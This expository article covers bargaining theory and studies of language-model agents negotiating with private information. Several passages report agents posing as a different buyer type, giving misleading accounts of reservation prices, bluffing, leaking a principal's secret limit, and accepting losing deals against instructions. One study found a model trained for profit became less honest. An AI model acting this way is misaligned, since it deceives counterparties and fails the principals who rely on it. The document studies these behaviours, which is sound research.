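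The warning's effect depended on how many agents received it. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's times, the typical journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. When only a few agents avoided the emptier road, they reduced the crowding on it.

The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the emptier road, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their journeys, respectively. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. More advanced models won't necessarily do better, though. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even when given the tip without the warning, and its journeys averaged 92 minutes.

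People coped much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants for 12 groups of 20, and paid them more for shorter journeys. Their journeys averaged 62 minutes, both when they were given yesterday's times and when they were given the tip and warning. As in the queueing experiments, the groups stayed near balance while their members behaved very differently from one another. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the session. By contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents, also in groups of 20, followed the tip less than a tenth of the time after the warning.

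Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents. All the groups had 20 drivers and received the tip and warning.

| AI agents in the group | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They knew that some drivers were AI agents but not how many, and their guesses averaged 63 percent when the true figure was 25 percent. They could still learn from their own journeys which road was faster. Anyone who had delegated the choice to one of the 15 agents would have spent almost twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves.

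The instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged the agents to second-guess one another, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test a version without it. They also ran the all-human and all-agent groups at different times. But all 50 agents could have avoided the worst results by tossing a coin each morning, which would have made their journeys average 60.8 minutes.

Copies of one model have particular trouble when they need to make different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that could not communicate and found that they often did better than equilibrium play in two-player games where they had to make the same choice. When they had to choose differently, copies of several open-weight models often did worse than equilibrium play.

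Random choice also did well in *DPBench* (2026), in which five agents compete for shared resources and can deadlock, each waiting for another. When all five moved at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 percent of runs, GPT-5.2 in 25 percent, and agents that moved at random in 13 percent. Taking turns eliminated deadlock for all three but did not help Claude Opus 4.5, which chose to wait so often that 60 percent of its runs ended in a standoff.

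## Human bargaining against a deadline

A negotiated deal takes effect only when both sides agree, unlike a bet in a pool or a place in a queue, which needs no one else's approval. Both sides may also prefer many possible deals to no deal. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer and the owner would sell it for 15,000. Each would accept any price in between if that were the only way to get a deal, and each may know this about the other. Schelling argued that a party in this position can gain by giving up its own freedom to concede.

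In his example, the buyer wants to pay no more than 16,000 dollars for the house. Announcing this limit may not convince the owner, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit 5,000 dollars if they pay more than 16,000. Buying at 17,000 would now leave the buyer 2,000 dollars worse off than not buying. The bet has lowered the buyer's reservation price to 16,000, and an owner who knows about it can only take that price or lose the sale.

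The owner can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it, since the third party collects nothing if the house sells for 16,000. Schelling concludes that such a bet works better if the third party is hard to reach. If the buyer is a company whose directors cannot meet for months, it could instead send an agent who has no authority to pay more. Union leaders can similarly commit themselves by persuading their members to expect a high wage, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less.

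Schelling compares these tactics to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who could still have prevented an accident. A commitment leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent a breakdown. This fails if the other side has already committed. Suppose the buyer and the owner bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer as soon as they sign it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, the buyer may be bound to 16,000 and the owner to 19,000, so there is no sale.

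### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose two people, A and B, have 100 dollars to divide. Each may first bind themselves to accept no less than 60. If neither does, they split the money evenly, and if only one does, the other accepts 40. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B stays flexible | B insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A insists on 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

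A does best by insisting on 60 if B stays flexible and by staying flexible if B insists. In two equilibria, only one of them insists. In a third, each insists with 20 percent probability, so they deadlock 4 percent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 48.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford published a formal model of this problem in which neither side knows in advance whether its commitment will hold. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes the model's two stages. First, both sides state their demands at the same time. Then, if the demands add up to more than there is to share, each side learns its penalty for backing down and decides whether to do so.

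In the 100-dollar example, suppose that each attempt to insist on 60 holds with probability q. If an attempt doesn't hold, that person can back down at no cost, and if both can back down, they split the money evenly. If B tries to insist, A expects 50 − 10q by staying flexible and 50(1 − q²) by trying too, so trying is better if q is less than 20 percent. Trying is also better if B stays flexible, so when q is below 20 percent, each side should try regardless of what the other does.

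When q, the chance that an attempted commitment holds, is 10 percent, both sides try to commit because the other's attempt will probably fail. Both commitments hold in about one negotiation in a hundred, which causes a deadlock. Each side therefore expects 49.50 dollars, slightly less than if neither had tried.

Larger demands make the problem worse. If each side could try to insist on 90, a flexible opponent would risk ending up with only 10, so trying would be the better choice for any q below 80 percent. With q just below 80 percent, the two would deadlock in almost 64 percent of negotiations.

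In Crawford's model, the two sides choose their own demands. In Dutta's simplified version, each side's cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole amount at stake. If the chance of the high cost is above zero but below one half, every equilibrium has some chance of disagreement.

That result depends on the cost being all or nothing. Dutta also studied a case in which the cost can take any value in a range. Both sides face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. In this case, no equilibrium ends in disagreement. A larger demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, so the other side is more likely to hold out. Each side therefore wants to make the smaller of two incompatible demands.

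Negotiators can often try again after a failed round. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) allows for this and assumes that a side loses more the further it backs down. Some equilibria begin with extreme demands that soften over time, so the two sides agree after a delay.

People use commitments less than they should according to these theories. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 12 euros in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner every round. The proposer suggested a division, which the responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

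In one version, the responder could first make a binding public commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. A responder who cared only about money would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros they would get anyway. No responder did this, and the most common commitment was 6 euros, half of the total. When both students could bind themselves, the responders' commitments clustered even more tightly around half, and the proposers also tended to commit to half.

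These modest commitments were compatible, so they didn't produce the deadlock in Crawford's model. In the later rounds, nearly all pairs reached agreement in both versions with commitments, while rejections remained common when nobody could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the results. The equal split was also easy to identify, which must have helped. Many real negotiations have no such obvious answer.

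### Agreements in the final seconds

A deadline limits how long each side can hold out. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, examined when people reach agreement if they can make offers at any time before a fixed deadline.

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes the series of experiments from which this work grew. Two people at separate computers had to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, typically 5 dollars for one person and 20 for the other. They could send messages and binding proposals at any time, and accepted a proposal by sending the same one back. A clock on the screen showed the time, and if time ran out before they agreed, both got nothing.

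Roughly two-fifths of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. According to *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003), this clustering near the deadline varied much less with the experimental conditions than other features of the outcome did. The paper also cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

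Crawford reports that in three earlier experiments with these rules, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree before time ran out, although any division would have given both people something.

Because their prizes differed, the two people could argue for different fair divisions of the tickets. An equal split gives each a 50 percent chance of winning. But if the person with the 5-dollar prize gets 80 tickets and the other gets 20, each can expect to win 4 dollars on average. When both people knew both prizes, agreements averaged about halfway between these two divisions. Disagreements were most common when both knew enough to argue for more than one fair division, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

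### Why people wait for the deadline

There was no penalty for waiting in these experiments, and Crawford points out that all that mattered was the lowest share each person would accept by the deadline. Someone who would settle for 50 tickets but hopes for 65 gains nothing by accepting 50 early, and loses the chance that the other person will concede first. If both think this way, they either agree at the last moment or misjudge each other and fail to agree. This accounts for the late agreements and the disagreements, including why disagreements were more common when each person could defend a different division.

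Other theories attribute delay to private information. A seller with another buyer waiting can risk a breakdown, and may hold out to prove it. This probably happens in many real negotiations, but it can't easily explain why agreements in the experiments came so late under such varied conditions. Even when the people in those experiments did not know each other's prize, they knew which divisions were possible and that each of them wanted more tickets.

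A rejection can also act as a commitment. Gneezy and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann in which people who reject an offer cannot later accept a worse one. If A offers B $40 and B refuses, B can no longer settle for $35. An early offer therefore strengthens the other side's position, so in the model both sides wait until the deadline. The lottery-ticket experiments had no such rule, although some people may have been reluctant to accept less than they had refused.

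Each side may also be waiting to make the last offer. If the other side has no time to make a counteroffer, it must take the offer or get nothing. In theory, someone who cares only about money will then accept almost any amount.

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test this. A proposer offers the responder some of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either make a higher offer or end the game, in which case both get nothing. Any agreement must give each player at least one token.

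Without a deadline, the responder should in theory keep refusing until the offer reaches 24, because the proposer always prefers raising an offer to getting nothing. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last moment and offer 1. The table shows the results for 96 people who each played 25 rounds. The last two columns give average earnings in tokens, including the rounds without agreement.

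| Deadline | Offer predicted in theory | Average accepted offer | Rounds without agreement | Proposer's earnings | Responder's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 13.3 | 13% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% | 11.3 | 8.2 |

The deadline helped proposers, but much less than the theory predicts. With one minute to bargain, proposers earned 1.1 tokens more than with no deadline, while responders earned 3.4 tokens less. Most of what responders lost did not go to proposers, because more rounds ended without agreement.

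Even without a deadline, some proposers ended the game when in theory they should have raised their offer. Of the 128 times a responder refused 13 tokens, 25 ended with both players getting nothing, so a responder who turned down 13 in the hope of 14 could expect only about 11.3.

Proposers gained more from a deadline when they could turn to a second responder after failing to agree with the first. In the last five rounds of this version, the average accepted offer was 10.1 tokens without a deadline and 7.1 with a three-minute one.

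### A last-moment offer needs an answer

An eBay sniper, who bids just before the auction closes, only needs the bid to arrive in time, because the seller has already agreed to sell to the highest bidder. A negotiator's last-moment offer also needs the other side to accept it before the deadline, so it has to leave time for a reply and be good enough to accept.

Suppose A can split $100 evenly now, or wait and offer B $30 in the final seconds. If three-quarters of people in B's position would accept $30, and every reply arrives in time, A can expect to make 0.75 × $70, or $52.50, by waiting. If one reply in five arrives too late, this falls to $42. An experienced eBay bidder can accept a similar risk that a bid arrives too late, because rivals can respond only by bidding higher. In a negotiation, the other side can also refuse out of anger, which leaves both worse off.

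The consequences of failure also differ. When a sniper's bid doesn't go through, another buyer usually wins the item, and the sniper can often bid on a similar one. When a negotiation fails at the deadline, both sides lose what they would have gained from the deal. They can avoid this by agreeing to extend the deadline, but if both expect an extension, B can refuse the 30 dollars without risking much, so A gains little by waiting.

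### Offers that expire

A negotiator can also create a deadline for the other side by making an offer that expires. Employers sometimes do this to make applicants decide before they hear from other employers.

Suppose an applicant has a job offer they value at 60. Tomorrow they have an even chance of getting an offer worth 100, and otherwise they will have to take a job worth 10. If the first offer expires tonight, refusing it gives them an expected 55, so they accept the 60. If it stays open, they can wait and take the better job if it comes, for an expected 80. The deadline lowers the applicant's expected value by 20, but it lets the first employer hire someone it would otherwise lose half the time.

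The tactic also depends on the applicant keeping their word. If they could accept tonight and withdraw tomorrow for a penalty of 10, they would take the first job as insurance and leave if the better offer came. Their expected result would be 75, and the employer would again lose them half the time.

Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth tested both conditions in *Market Culture* (2009). In the laboratory markets, firms could hire at any of several stages, but applicants' quality became clear only gradually. One set of rules allowed offers that expired immediately and made acceptances binding. Another required offers to stay open. A third allowed offers to expire but let applicants break an earlier acceptance by paying a penalty.

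When offers could expire and acceptances were binding, firms hired early, before they could tell who the best applicants were, and the matches were worse. Removing either condition led firms to hire later and improved the matches. A market can therefore discourage early hiring by letting people back out of early acceptances, even if offers can still expire. Many American graduate schools, for example, have long let students who accept funding early withdraw until April 15.

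The harm in the experiment came from combining binding acceptances with expiring offers before important information had arrived. Binding acceptances usually protect both sides from uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that they are harmful in general. An employer who already knows which applicant is best, and has no reason to expect new information, loses little by settling early.

### Telling the other side about a deadline

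Negotiators with a deadline often keep it secret because they fear the other side will wait until they give in. Don Moore (2004) tested this belief in *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation*. People expected to do worse if they revealed their deadline, but those who revealed it tended to do better.

They had overlooked that a final deadline applies to both sides. If a buyer has to leave at noon and the negotiation can't continue afterwards, the seller also has only until noon to make a deal. A seller who doesn't know about the deadline will concede slowly, while the buyer hurries to finish.

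For example, suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars. Each starts by demanding 90 and lowers the demand at a steady rate, planning to reach 30 when time runs out. If both know they have 10 minutes, each concedes 6 dollars a minute, and they agree on an even split after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Now suppose only one knows about the 10-minute limit and keeps it secret, while the other thinks they have 30 minutes. The informed person still concedes 6 dollars a minute, but the other concedes only 2. They reach agreement just as time runs out, with 30 dollars for the informed person and 70 for the other.

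People who predict that disclosing their deadline will hurt them seem to focus on their own time pressure and give too little weight to the pressure the other side would feel if it knew about the deadline.

A deadline ends the talks for both sides, unlike a cost of delay that falls on only one. If the buyer is paying 200 dollars a night for a hotel while the talks continue, the seller pays nothing for waiting, and revealing the bill may encourage the seller to hold out. Revealing a noon deadline also helps the buyer less if the seller has another buyer lined up for the afternoon, because the seller can still sell after this buyer leaves. The seller also has to believe the deadline is real, and may doubt it because a buyer who is free to stay has the same reason to claim a noon departure.

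## Language models negotiating with private information

A negotiator can gain by revealing a final deadline because it applies to both sides. A reservation price, the worst price a party would accept, applies only to that party, and an agent that reveals it usually harms its principal, the person or firm it represents. In a typical case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, the owner of a used Honda is asking 15,000 dollars, would accept 12,000, and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer then asks for the lowest price the seller would take.

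Suppose the owner would accept as little as 12,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 14,000, so a sale creates a total gain of 2,000. The owner's expected gain is that total multiplied by the chance of a deal and the owner's share. With a 90 percent chance of a deal and an even split, the owner expects 900 dollars. If the agent reveals the owner's minimum and the owner's share drops to 40 percent, the expected gain falls to 720. But suppose the buyer is about to walk away, so the chance of a deal is only 60 percent if the agent stays silent. The owner then expects 600, and revealing the minimum would help if it raised the chance to 90 percent, since the owner would expect 720.

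Some private information also affects the total value of the deal. A supplier who knows how many units a buyer needs can offer a more valuable contract, but can also guess how much the buyer would pay for it.

### A buyer that knows how much it can sell

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gave language models this problem. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate over a quantity and a total payment. A high-type buyer expects to sell about 80 units and a low-type buyer about 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows its type, while the seller knows only that the two types are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

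The best order is 80 units for a high type and 40 for a low type. After allowing for unsold units, the two sides have about $2,161 to share if the type is high and about $961 if it is low. If a high type poses as a low type and orders 40 units, the total falls to $1,200.

In this game, each side's payoff shrinks with every round of delay. The rate depends on that side's discount factor, which both sides know. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff loses 10 percent of its value each round, so a deal in round three is worth 81 percent of the same deal in round one. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 16 percent.

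Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response given its beliefs about the other, and both revise their beliefs after seeing the other's moves. Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu derived the equilibrium in 2015 for negotiations that the seller opens, and Liang and Xu worked out a version for those the buyer opens.

When the buyer opens, its order reveals its type in round one, and it offers just enough money for the seller to accept. When the seller opens, it makes an offer that a high-type buyer accepts and a low-type buyer rejects. If both discount factors are 0.9, this offer is 80 units for about 3,537 dollars. A high type gains about 1,023 dollars by accepting, but a low type would lose about 1,137. The low type's refusal reveals its type, and it makes a counteroffer in round two. Across all conditions, negotiations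 in equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

A high type may be tempted to order 40 units at the price a low type would pay. The table shows what it would gain when the buyer opens, calculated from the equilibrium formulas. The last column shows how often the language models tried this, whichever side opened.

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | High type's gain from ordering 80 | High type's gain from posing as low | High-type turns in which the models posed as low |
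|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2,026 | 1,140 | 14.0% |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1,137 | 745 | 17.8% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 584 | 499 | 14.0% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 338 | 389 | 9.2% |

A high type gains from posing as a low type only in the last row, where an impatient buyer faces a patient seller. A low type there has to make its order too small to be worth copying. It orders about 38 units instead of 40, which lowers its gain from 150 to 147 dollars. A high type that copied this order would get 338 dollars, no more than it gets by being honest.

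### How nine models bargained

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations, in which each model negotiated against a copy of itself. The prompts explained the payoffs and the rules but not the equilibrium strategy. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

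When buyers opened, their first requests revealed their types, averaging 77.8 units for high types and 41.6 for low types. When sellers opened, they proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best orders for the two types. An order of 60 loses about 366 dollars of the possible gain with either type. It is also a poor way to find out the buyer's type, because a high type would profit at any price a low type could afford. The sellers' opening quantities correlated only weakly with the final ones (0.16, compared with 0.91 when buyers opened).

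Liang and Xu link the extra rounds to these uninformative openings, but the openings can't fully explain them, because negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99). In equilibrium, the buyer's opening offer reveals its type and ends the negotiation at once. The models' buyers revealed their types almost as clearly, so most of the extra rounds in those negotiations were probably spent haggling over the payment.

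Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each buyer's message and private reasoning at every turn to check whether buyers were hiding their types. On average, high-type buyers posed as low types in 13.8 percent of their turns, while low types posed as high types in 1.3 percent. Low types tried to signal their real type in 64.7 percent of turns, and high types in 21.9 percent. These differences match the incentives, because a low type benefits if the seller knows it can't pay much.

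However, the buyers did not adjust to those incentives. High types posed least often when they were impatient, the only condition in the table where posing would have benefited them. The stronger models posed more often than the weaker ones, so greater ability seems to bring more posing but not better judgment about when to pose. The percentages are approximate because they depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

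In a separate count of only what buyers told the seller, high types truthfully revealed their demand, directly or by implication, in 48 percent of turns and misled the seller about it in 4 percent. Much of this disclosure did not hurt them, because a buyer that wants 80 units has to ask for them, and in equilibrium a high type that opens the negotiation asks for them immediately.

### What the extra rounds cost

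Before discounting for delay, the models' contracts achieved 95.4 percent of the maximum total gain. After discounting, they achieved 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. The loss from delay ranged from 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the discount factors.

The strongest models from each company scored 98.9 percent before discounting, and the weakest scored 91.0. But the strongest bargained for 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75, and the discount for the extra delay erased their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds, and discounting cut its score from 98.7 to 50.8 percent. The extra rounds don't seem necessary for a good contract, since GPT-5.2 finished sooner when it reasoned for longer before each move, and its contracts were no worse.

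These losses depend on discount factors that the researchers chose. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a firm whose agents finish within a minute may lose almost nothing by waiting. Discounting is more realistic if someone has to approve each offer or if the other side might leave. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from a comparison in which both sides had been patient, negotiations lengthened from an average of 3.39 rounds to 4.02, still well short of the ten-round limit. By contrast, people who lost nothing by waiting often settled in the final seconds.

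The weaker models also made a more basic mistake. In 19.2 percent of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it expected to lose money, despite instructions not to. The strongest models never did this. A program that checks the profit before an agent accepts would catch such errors.

### How exact knowledge can prevent a trade

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents haggle less when they know more about the other side. The study ran ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market and varied what each agent knew about the others. In the main experiments, copies of the same model filled every role, and all the models used a low reasoning setting.

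One market was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each wanting to trade one unit. All six submitted a price at the same time and could not revise it. The program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint of their prices.

In one version, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also knew every exact value and cost. The table shows the gains from completed trades as a percentage of the maximum.

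| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact knowledge lowered the total for nine of the ten models. The agents still lined up in the right order, and the matched pairs could have produced more than 99 percent of the possible gain. But sellers asked for more above their costs, and buyers in nearly all the models offered less relative to their values. As a result, many pairs' prices did not meet.

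Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 dollars and a seller can supply it for 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 68 and the seller ask for 52, and they trade at 60. If both figures are public, the seller might ask for 70, knowing the buyer could pay almost 80, and the buyer might bid 50, knowing the seller could accept little more than 40. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of 40 dollars.

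Exact knowledge doesn't settle which price to choose. If both agents submit the same price, whether 50, 60 or 70, neither can gain by changing it. They are in the same position as two negotiators who each commit to a demand before hearing the other's. The losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a substantial gain, because each side could then demand more.

The problem also occurs when one model plays the buyers and a different model plays the sellers. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four of the models, and each pairing did 5 to 15 percentage points worse with exact information.

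### When exact values help

In another of the markets, two agents traded goods and could talk before agreeing. Suppose A has three apples and one pear, and B has one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 45 and a pear at 55, while B values an apple at 95 and a pear at 5. If they swap three apples for three pears, A gains 30 and B gains 270. If A knows B's exact values, it can offer one apple for all three pears instead. A then gains 120 and B gains 80. B still does better than with no trade, but the total gain falls from 300 to 200.

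When agents knew the other side's exact values, not just which good it preferred, GPT-6 Sol made more offers of this kind, and its total gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum. In markets where B had the better opportunity to make such offers, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5, so disclosing A's values hurt A's principal.

Claude Sonnet 5 used the same information to find better trades, and its total rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. Both sides gained, regardless of which was better placed to exploit the other. GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum with rankings alone, so it had much less room to improve than Sonnet 5.

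Exact values also helped more when the trade was harder to work out. With ten goods instead of two, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent.

The remaining market had one buyer, one seller and one item. Exact information helped here when only a narrow range of prices would suit both sides. In one negotiation between two copies of Sonnet 5, the item cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Each knew that a profitable price existed but not what it was. The seller asked for $70, the buyer offered $32, and the seller came down to $55. The buyer calculated in its private reasoning that it would lose money and should refuse, but it accepted anyway, and a safeguard blocked the deal. If they had known each other's figures, they could have settled at about $38.

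The agents don't have to see each other's figures for this to work. In one experiment, Erdogan and colleagues gave both sides' exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model, which proposed a trade that each side could accept or reject. The four models tested came close to the maximum total gain. When they had negotiated directly in the same markets, they did worse with exact values than with rankings. A mediator that knew little did worse than direct negotiation, because it had no conversation to learn from. As with sealed bids between agents, the principals have to trust whoever receives their figures.

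### How much offers and messages reveal

An agent that never states its reservation price can still reveal it through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of 3,000 dollars. It offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. The second increase, 100, is 40 percent of the first, 250. If the insurer assumes that increases will keep shrinking at this rate, it can estimate that the offers will level off at about 3,017.

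Rani tested how well a program could make such estimates. A fixed rule generated 3,000 negotiations in which the buyer's budget was between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. The buyer started low and moved towards its budget, reaching it if the negotiation lasted until the final round. Rani trained three kinds of prediction program on past negotiations, then had them estimate the buyer's budget in new negotiations from the offers, their timing and the outcome. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 300 dollars of the true budget, which is 5 percent of the range.

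The prediction programs were correct 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for always guessing the average budget. When Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, accuracy fell to between 33 and 40 percent. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97.0 to 90.4 percent, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The programs had learned from offers without noise, so the protection would probably be weaker against a program trained on noisy offers.

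The 82 percent figure applies to a simple rule that leads straight to the budget. A language model may concede less predictably or reveal more in its messages. There seems to be no equally direct measurement for language models, but several studies have counted what they disclose. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents with various kinds of private information negotiated in groups. When the instructions only implied that the information was private, GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0 percent of the private items and partly revealed or hinted at another 48.8 percent, as judged by GPT-5. The hints matter because a counterparty can combine them with the pattern of offers.

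Models also give false impressions of their reservation prices. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries and other cheap goods, and asked GPT-5.2 to rate their honesty about these prices from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). Agents that knew both sides' reservation prices averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice described $1.95 as a fair price.

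In Liang and Xu's study, agents made false claims about constraints in 9.4 percent of about 13,000 turns. They bluffed about commitment, by calling an offer final while privately planning to continue, in only 0.7 percent of turns.

An agent that hides its limit can lose its principal a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at $26.60. The buyer offered $23.30, then $25 and finally $26, which was $0.60 below its limit. The seller said each time that the offer was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that $25 would be profitable. It refused the last offer and gave up a gain of $3.60.

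### Whether the other side can use a leaked limit

In an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a buyer and a seller, both language models, each submitted a price and a message in every round, for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the asking price. When only one side knew both reservation prices, it got between 28 and 42 percent of the possible gain. This held for all five models, whether the buyer or the seller was informed. Standard theory predicts that the informed side should get most of the gain.

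The uninformed agents did better because they opened more aggressively. They knew only the range containing the other side's limit, and about two-thirds of the time they opened with a price beyond the actual limit. Informed agents knew that such a price would fail, so they opened more modestly and then conceded more. They treated the other side's limit as a guide to what was reasonable instead of pressing for a price close to it.

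An agent shouldn't rely on this weakness, because training can remove it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for individual users, takes the cautious approach of calculating how much harm each disclosure would do if the opponent exploited it ruthlessly.

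The danger is also greater when the other side can make the last offer. Erdogan and colleagues ran a version of their one-item market with only two messages, so one side named a price and the other accepted or refused. When GPT-5.1 sellers named the price, they took an average of 68.8 percent of the gain in completed deals if they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3 percent if both sides knew the exact figures. When the buyer named the price, the same change in information cut the seller's share from 27.4 to 0.4 percent. People often refuse such lopsided offers, but these agents accepted enough of them for the tactic to work.

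With six messages and exact information, sellers got 74.5 percent of the gain when they opened and 32.6 percent when the buyer opened. Most models divided the gain more evenly when they had longer to talk, but Grok 4.7 did not. Its sellers still got 98.7 percent when they opened.

GPT-5.1 also became more demanding near the end. In a six-message negotiation, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer. With exact information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached the fifth message, and in 13 of those the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, 5 of 30 negotiations reached the fifth message, and in 2 of those the agent demanded more.

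### How far the choice of model matters

An agent that concedes slowly reveals less about its price limit and has more time to learn about the other side's. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 15,000 simulated negotiations over second-hand and retail goods. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Neither side knew the other's limit, and in a third of the negotiations no price would have suited both.

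The most successful model opened far from its limit and conceded gradually over several rounds. It got the largest share of the gain and closed the most deals, so its tough opening did not drive the other side away. The model with the smallest share and the fewest deals conceded quickly as a buyer, which revealed how much it was willing to pay before the seller had given anything up. The prompts advised all the models to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice.

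People may not notice that a weaker agent is costing them money, since they see only the final deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment from December 2025, about seventy employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents negotiated in four channels, two of which mixed the larger Opus model with the smaller Haiku. Liang and Xu, who cite the experiment, report that the more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones.

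Liang and Xu found the same pattern within one company's models. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of 931 dollars selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made 680 dollars when they switched roles. But a model's ability was a poor guide to its results against other companies' models. Qwen3-Max was one of the strongest models in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 21 percent of the gain against Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent against GPT-5.2. It looked like a strong buyer against its own copies, getting 91 percent of the gain, largely because the copy was an equally weak seller.

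The discount factors in the prompts affected the division of the gain more than the choice of model did. When models from different companies negotiated, buyers got 81 percent of the gain on average if only the buyer was patient, and 46 percent if only the seller was. A principal can use this by telling its agent to be more patient than the principal really is. For principals with a true discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when the prompt gave 0.9 instead.

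This resembles Schelling's example of a company that sends an agent with no authority to pay more. But in the experiment, each side learned the other's discount factor from its prompt and had no reason to doubt it. An agent that merely claims to be patient gives the other side much less reason to concede.

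## How to test when an agent commits

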